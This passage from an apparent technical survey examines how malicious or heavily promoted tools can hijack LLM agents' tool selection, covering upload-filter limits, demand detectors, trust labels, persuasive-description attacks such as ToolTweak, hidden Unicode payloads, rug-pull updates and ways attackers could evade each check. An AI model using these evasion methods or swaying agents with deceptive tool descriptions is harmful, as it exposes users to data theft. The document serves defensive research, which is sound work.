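TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event. Flagging a group is one such event, so the filter's chances of flagging an attack and an honest group can differ by at most TV. If TV is 0.05 and the filter flags 1 per cent of honest groups, it can catch at most 6 per cent of attacks. The attacker can choose how widely to spread the documents, and will do so to make TV as small as possible.

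The proof assumes that attack groups and honest groups are the same size, and that the filter's decision depends only on the vectors, the reference queries and possibly chance. Under those assumptions the inequality always holds, but it limits the defender only if TV is close to zero. The main evidence that TV is close to zero is that the classifier found no difference between the two distributions, but a better classifier might find one.

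The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the text, and Pathak and Sharma tested only one of these, which was based on perplexity. Their claim to defeat every filter at upload therefore goes further than the proof. A registry can read a tool's description and often its code, so the limit applies to its hub checks but not to every check it can run before publishing a tool.

Proof of where a document came from is another exception. A filter that checks the source can distinguish a known company's documents from those of an account created yesterday, even if the two groups have identical vectors. Jawad and Brunel tested a simple version on a tool library, allowing each publisher at most two of the five places on the shortlist. When one account had published all the attacker's tools, they could no longer fill the shortlist, and the attack's success fell from 84.8 to 41.4 per cent. However,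 an attacker with three accounts could still fill all five places.

Rejecting every untrusted source would shut out many honest publishers. Pathak and Sharma point out that this policy keeps false positives to 1 per cent only if the operator already trusts 99 per cent of honest sources.

### Demand as a signal

A system can check whether anyone wants a document only after it has served some queries, so a filter at upload can't do this. Pathak and Sharma propose a detector that flags a query if many of its top results are new and few other queries return those documents. An honest upload on a new topic also fills the top results with new documents, but many different questions about the topic return them, while few queries besides the target return the attack's documents.

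In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, this detector caught every attack at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. It flagged none of the 714 ordinary queries that returned new honest documents. Like spam mass, it compares a document's rank with independent evidence that the document deserves that rank, but it takes this evidence from real queries instead of trusted pages.

Pathak and Sharma list ways to evade the detector but didn't test any of them. An attacker could target popular queries, spread the documents over several queries, add them slowly enough that they no longer count as new, or send fake queries to create demand.

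### One tool document instead of ten

The limit on upload filters also applies to a single document, since the proof works for groups of any size. In the experiments, a lone document placed exactly at the target query's position passed the gate for 50.6 per cent of 10,200 queries. For the other queries, the attacker usually had to shift the document only slightly, and it kept a typical similarity of 0.986 to the target. The gate accepted between 9 and 78 per cent of unshifted documents, depending on which of five models produced the vectors.

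A lone malicious document is also harder to detect, because there are no other malicious documents for it to resemble. This matters less in question answering, where one false passage has to compete with nine honest ones. ToolHijacker's ablation showed that a tool document needs only one place on the shortlist, provided its wording persuades the model. Dai and colleagues' imitations keep the meaning of an honest description, so their vectors probably resemble those of honest competitors. For such tools, TV may well be close to zero, and the argument is better supported than in the original experiments.

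The demand detector is less likely to work against a single malicious tool. It flags results dominated by new documents, but one malicious tool on a shortlist of five looks the same as one honest new tool. It also relies on the attack having no real demand. A malicious tool that imitates a weather tool gets real demand from hundreds of differently worded requests, which the detector counts as a sign of honesty.

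An operator could instead record how often the model picks a tool once the search has returned it. A new tool that suddenly takes nearly all the requests from an established one deserves a closer look, but a better honest tool would do the same. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the imitation about as often as it chose the honest original when there was no attack, so an operator couldn't tell the two apart by this rate alone.

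### Who has the data

A registry usually can't measure demand. It can count downloads and searches on its own site, but users send their requests to an agent, and the agent's software or a search service run by the model's provider looks for the tool. The operators of that software or service could run a demand detector, but the registry, which decides whether to remove a tool, would need them to share their data.

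Even operators may have too little data on most tools. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that a few tools account for most of the calls made by the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw. Those tools are built in, so the finding is only indirect evidence about registries, but downloads on ClawHub are also concentrated in a small share of skills. If a task accounts for one request in 100,000, an operator would need about 1.4 million requests to see it 14 times. Demand therefore takes longest to measure for rarely requested tasks, where it is most useful as a warning sign.

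Users are exposed to the attack while the evidence accumulates. Pathak gives a formula for a gate that learns from the queries it serves:

times served = min(K, H + d)

K is the number of queries in the period that would return the malicious document, H is how many of those arrive before the gate starts collecting evidence, and d is how many more the gate needs before it can act. If K is 50, H is 5 and d is 14, the system serves the document 19 times before removing it. A misleading passage might do limited harm in 19 answers, but a malicious tool can copy a user's passwords the first time an agent calls it.

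Attackers can also fake demand, as Silverfort's researchers did by inflating download counts on ClawHub. Fake requests to an agent would cost more than fake downloads because a model has to process each one, but an attacker targeting a rare task would need only a few dozen to make a tool appear to be in demand.

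## What changes when the model reads the text

The wording of a tool's description can affect whether a model chooses that tool, whereas a web page's wording can't change its TrustRank score. An operator who has a trust score for each tool can have a program remove low-scoring tools before the model reads anything, or can give the model the scores along with the descriptions and let it use both to choose.

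### Filtering by trust or showing it to the model

A score shown to the model has to compete with the description next to it, which can pull the other way.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured how strong that pull can be. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between pairs of tools with equivalent functions. Wang added praise with no checkable content, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", to one tool in the pair. Four kinds of praise together raised that tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. The praise multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 23 for nano and 10 for mini.

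Suppose a model is choosing between two equally attractive tools, and a "low trust" label on one divides its odds of being picked by 10, a figure invented for illustration. The model then picks the labelled tool 1 time in 11, or 9 per cent of the time. If the tool's description also contains praise that multiplies its odds by 23, and the label and praise act independently, the odds become 23/10 = 2.3 and the model picks it 70 per cent of the time. If a filter removed the tool instead, the model could not pick it.

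Real labels have some effect. In exploratory tests with five models, Wang found that marking the promoted tool "Sponsored" lowered its share by 26 to 34 points for four of them and by 3 points for DeepSeek-V3. Star ratings lowered it by 13 to 42 points. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners clearly changed the tool's share only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it fell by 12 points. Most models still favoured the promoted tool when it was labelled, and the tests did not use a description written to counter the label, which an attacker could write.

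TrustPropRAG's scores likewise helped more when they were used to rank documents than when they were shown to the model. A filter shuts out honest new tools, but an operator could let some in by admitting unknown tools only when the search finds no trusted tool for the task. That would protect common tasks such as weather forecasts, which have established tools, but leave rare tasks exposed to malicious ones.

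### How well models judge a source

An attacker's text can also influence the result of a filter written in code if a language model calculates the score it uses from the descriptions. AuthRank has this weakness because a model infers its citations from what the documents contain.

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested how well five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters judge the authority of a source. They used 10,000 web domains with known PageRank scores from 0 to 9. In one test, a model scored ten domains at once, one from each level. They then calculated the correlation between the model's ranking and the PageRank order, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

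Qwen3-32B reached a correlation of 0.74 from the domain names alone. When it also received text from each site, the correlation fell to 0.63. The correlation for the smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues think the extra text draws the models' attention to style and other surface features.

The text did help with close comparisons. When two sites differed by less than 2 points, Qwen3-32B picked the more authoritative one 37 per cent of the time from the names and 73 per cent with the text. When they differed by more than 5 points, it was right 99 per cent of the time from the names and 95 per cent with the text. Two little-known tool publishers are a close comparison, the case in which a model would rely most on text that an attacker may have written. The web pages in this test weren't written to mislead the models.

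In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues used the models' judgments to filter documents. They collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects prone to misinformation and ten web pages for each question. Without a filter, the models answered 51 to 58 per cent correctly, little better than guessing. When a model first scored the pages by their web addresses alone and kept the top three, accuracy rose to between 64 and 75 per cent. Keeping the three most relevant pages instead gave 42 to 58 per cent, which was worse than no filter for four of the five models.

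This suggests that a tool library could have one model rate publishers without reading their descriptions, then have a program use the ratings as a filter. But the method depends on what the model already knows about a publisher. When the same models judged how well known various people and works were, Qwen3-32B's best correlation was 0.90 for films and 0.53 for songs, which have far fewer Wikipedia links. Most publishers of agent skills are probably more obscure than either, and an attacker can choose a publisher name that sounds official.

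### Why demotion protects less

On the Web, moving spam lower in the results was usually enough, and someone who opened a spam page could go back and try the next result. An agent usually calls one tool from a shortlist, and the tool may already have run before anyone notices a mistake.

A model still sees a malicious tool that has been moved from first to fourth place on a shortlist of five. In a small exploratory test with five tools, Wang moved a tool with a sales-heavy description to different positions. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked it in every trial, whatever its position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 47 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent expected by chance.

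When t descriptions are alike, position affects which tool a model picks, but the preferred position varies by model. Given two identical listings, nano and mini picked the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second more often, so an operator who demotes a malicious tool from first to second could make that model more likely to select it.

A trust score therefore protects an agent mainly by pushing malicious tools off the shortlist. Demoting a tool lowers its retrieval probability only if the tool falls below place k. An operator who wants to rank tools by trust should apply the score to a larger set of candidates, then cut the list to five.

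### The model's own choice as a signal

The Web had no counterpart to the model's choice, which an operator can measure as often as needed before any user is exposed. This makes it possible to test how much of a tool's success comes from its wording. The operator has a separate model rewrite the descriptions of several competing tools in a plain, neutral style, then gives the same requests to the selecting model with the original descriptions and with the rewrites:

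wording effect = share chosen with original descriptions − share chosen with neutral rewrites

Each tool has to appear equally often in each position, because the effect of order, which was 72 points in Wang's tests, could otherwise hide the effect of wording.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The model chooses among four weather tools for 200 requests under each condition, and tool B has the most complete forecasts.

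| Tool | Original descriptions | Neutral rewrites | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 22% | +48 points |
| B | 14% | 38% | −24 points |
| C | 8% | 20% | −12 points |
| D | 8% | 20% | −12 points |

Tool A owes most of its popularity to its description. With 200 requests, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 10 points, so A's 48-point difference is worth investigating. If A were absent, B might win 45 per cent of the requests with the original descriptions and 42 per cent with the rewrites, a high share with a wording effect of only 3 points. The operator could therefore tell a popular tool from a heavily promoted one, which isn't possible from the selection rate alone.

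The test needs no links, seed set or user data, and it works on the day a tool appears. It also measures the half of the attack that hub detectors do not cover. ToolHijacker's ablation was in effect this kind of test, because it compared the full description with one that lacked the persuasive part.

Running this comparison on a whole registry would be expensive. With 10,000 tools in groups of four, having the model choose 400 times per group would take a million calls, and the result might differ for another model. An operator could save money by testing only new or changed tools. Nobody appears to have published this comparison as a detection method, but researchers have tried neutral rewriting as a defence.

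### What rewriting removes

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) built an attack that repeatedly revises a tool's name and description and keeps the version that is chosen for the most requests. They tested it on ten ToolBench tasks, each with five suitable tools and 100 requests, and shuffled the order of the tools. Without an attack, a tool was chosen for about 20 per cent of requests on average.

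The table compares ToolTweak with a simple attack that adds fixed sales phrases, such as "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide". It shows the share of requests for which the model selected the attacker's tool. As a defence, the model first rewrote every description in an objective style.

| Model | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak tuned against rewriting | Fixed phrases | Fixed phrases, rewritten |
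|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 32.7% |

Rewriting the descriptions reduced the fixed phrases' share of selections by 18 to 67 percentage points, but ToolTweak's by only 7 to 33. On gpt-oss-20B, the tool with the rewritten ToolTweak description still got more than three times its fair share of selections. A neutral-rewrite test would therefore detect crude promotion more easily than a tuned attack. When the attacker tuned the text with rewriting in place, rewriting lost part of its effect on the first four models and essentially all of it on Llama and Qwen.

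One reason is that the defence left the tools' names unchanged. Sneh and colleagues found that two otherwise identical tools, with names ending in "1" and "2", could have very different selection rates. The attack also put some of its bias into factual claims, which a faithful rewrite would preserve. A better test would replace the names with random codes, and might also remove unverified claims.

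Even that leaves the definitions of a tool's inputs, called parameters. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models released in 2026, changing one field at a time. All the tools they compared could do the job. When the models chose between two tools, renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of choices to between 1 and 10 per cent. Renaming the field "receiver" left the share between 35 and 51 per cent.

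Across the tasks, changing the parameters to the favoured form multiplied the odds of selection by a median of about 46 (a log-odds effect of 3.82). For the server's name, the median was about 4.4 (a log-odds effect of 1.48). An attacker could therefore gain an advantage through the parameters, which rewriting the description doesn't change. Sneh and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't change the parameters, but a publisher on an open registry can.

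Agents in these experiments also chose tools more often when the descriptions explained their parameters, and such explanations can be honest. If the neutral version omits them, a well-documented tool will appear to depend on promotion, but keeping every explanation and claim will also preserve many of the attacker's arguments for choosing the tool. The rewriting model therefore needs instructions for separating explanation from promotion. It also reads the suspect text, so it may be manipulated too.

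The descriptions in the attack by Dai and colleagues would be a hard test for a rewriter, which might preserve much of their effect because they already read like honest documentation.

### Replacing sales copy with fields

A registry could always use neutral descriptions, without trying to identify the tools that benefit from promotion. Wang recommends that registries show capabilities and limits in structured fields, keep providers' sales text away from the model that selects tools, and randomise the order of the tools. People could still read the sales text after the model has chosen.

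Wang tested the effect of fields on choices where only one tool could do the job. For example, a user wants to email 120 people, but one tool can reach only 3 recipients and the other can reach 500. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool, averaged over four such applications.

| Format | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

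Without praise, fields made little difference, so nano could usually compare the limits in ordinary prose. Fields mainly helped by weakening the effect of praise, though they didn't eliminate it. For GPT-5.4-mini, fields didn't help while the praise remained, but removing the praise did. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language.

These were the main preregistered studies, but the separate results for numeric limits come from later analysis. The studies cover two small models choosing between two tools, and Wang didn't test the recommendations as a complete registry design.

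Fields also make a publisher's claims easier to check. A registry can test whether a tool really emails 500 people, but not whether it is world-class. Without such checks, an attacker could enter a higher limit. Even with them, if a malicious imitation matches an honest tool's capabilities, their fields will be identical and random order will give each tool half the requests. An attacker who publishes three more imitations would get four fifths. Because an attacker can still gain requests by adding identities, removing persuasive text doesn't remove the registry's need for evidence about publishers.

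Some directories already restrict promotional wording. OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation bars tool names such as "pick_me" and "best", along with descriptions meant to make the model prefer one plugin's tools over another's. Anthropic rejects descriptions that promote products and services. Reviewers could use the neutral-rewrite test to check whether a description makes the model prefer a tool, even when no single phrase in it breaks the rules.

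### Honest sellers exaggerate too

A large wording effect is evidence of promotion, which is common among sellers who mean no harm. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created markets from real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. They first ran every tool on every target, so they knew which of 360 questions per platform each tool could answer. Buyer agents then chose tools from their descriptions alone.

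Each tool had a seller agent that knew what inputs the tool accepted, had seen an example of its output and could rewrite the tool's description in each of 19 rounds. The researchers told the agent only to get its tool selected more often, without encouraging exaggeration or asking for honesty. They tried five production models as sellers.

Descriptions came to claim more kinds of data in all 20 markets. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions averaged 0.4 claims that the tool failed to deliver for most targets. By the last rounds, the average was 0.9 to 1.6 with four of the seller models and 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator who treated every exaggerated description as malicious would therefore accuse many sellers whose agents had only followed an ordinary commercial instruction.

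The effect on buyers depended on how much the sellers exaggerated. With the first four seller models, buyers found answers about as often as before. When the sellers used Gemini 3.8 Flash, they copied one another until their descriptions were nearly indistinguishable. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list for 61 to 79 per cent of questions. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from random choice.

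The neutral-rewrite test could miss a market where every tool makes the same inflated claims. No tool gains an advantage there, so rewriting all the descriptions at once may hardly change the shares. An operator could instead rewrite one description at a time, but then every tool might appear to depend on its wording. Either way, a wording effect is a reason to check a tool, but an operator needs other evidence to remove it.

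Tang and colleagues suggest showing buyers a platform's records of what each tool returned. This would expose a tool that is advertised as supplying product prices but never does, though not one that supplies correct prices while copying the user's passwords.

### Cloaking and its counterparts

Comparing the version of a web page sent to a search engine with the version sent to a visitor can reveal cloaking, but one comparison isn't enough. Wu and Davison explain in the AIRWeb proceedings that news sites and pages with rotating advertisements differ between any two visits, whoever is visiting.

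They therefore downloaded each page four times, twice posing as a crawler and twice as a browser. For each page, they counted the words that appeared in both copies of one kind and in neither copy of the other:

score = |(C₁ ∩ C₂) \ (B₁ ∪ B₂)| + |(B₁ ∩ B₂) \ (C₁ ∪ C₂)|

C₁ and C₂ are the sets of words in the crawler's copies, and B₁ and B₂ are the sets of words in the browser's copies. The symbols ∩, ∪ and \ mean "in both", "in either" and "but not in", and the bars mean the number of words. If both crawler copies contain "cheap", "flights" and "Paris" and neither browser copy does, those words add 3 to the score. A word that appears in only one copy, such as one from an advertisement, adds nothing.

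Wu and Davison tested this on 47,170 pages from the top results for popular searches. With a threshold of eight words, they estimated that 90 per cent of the flagged pages treated crawlers differently. Among pages with a score above zero, the method caught 88 per cent of those that did. But of the 100 flagged pages they examined, only 33 were attempts to manipulate rankings, while 35 had acceptable differences, such as omitting advertisements from the crawler's version, and 32 were unclear.

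With tools, the attacker often aims to deceive the user. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, shows that text can reach the model without appearing on the screen where the user approves the tool. This is easier to check than cloaking on the Web because the text shown to the user and the text sent to the model come from the same data. The agent's software can compare the two before sending the text to the model, and refuse the tool if they differ.

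A publisher can also change a description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading them. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the software doesn't ask for approval again.

The software can detect changes to a definition by saving the approved copy, or a hash of it, and comparing it with what the server sends later. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and almost any edit produces a different one. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, workspaces for organisations keep a "frozen" snapshot of the approved tools. A developer's later changes take effect only after an administrator publishes them, and the enterprise version shows the differences.

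OpenAI's public directory is more permissive. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans published servers daily. If an automated check flags a changed description, the directory keeps the old one while the developer fixes or appeals the finding. Eligible changes that pass go live without a new submission, so a rug pull gets through if the check doesn't flag its new wording.

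### What comparing copies misses

Most changes are probably harmless. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the version histories of 515 servers and lists ordinary edits to descriptions among the patterns of change. In *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), 64.3 per cent of the skills studied on GitHub had at least two recorded versions. If the software asks for approval after every edit, users may start to approve changes without reading them.

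An attacker can also spread a change over many small edits. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, includes such gradual changes, which might not trigger an alarm individually. Comparing each new version with the first approved one, as well as the most recent, would show the total change.

Comparing descriptions over time won't reveal cloaking in the original sense, where a server consistently sends the registry's scanner one description and users another. A server could attempt this by recognising the scanner's network address. Wu and Davison mention a patent by Marc Najork that proposed a solution for the Web, in which a browser toolbar sends the search engine a signature of the page the user received. Agent software could send the registry a hash of each tool definition it received. Because a definition should vary less between visits than a news page does, a mismatch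 with the scanner's copy would be stronger evidence of cloaking than on the Web, although some servers may legitimately offer different tools to different accounts.

Comparing descriptions will not detect a change in a tool's code. *MCP-38* lists updates that add a back door without changing the tool's interface, and harmful updates to software a tool depends on.
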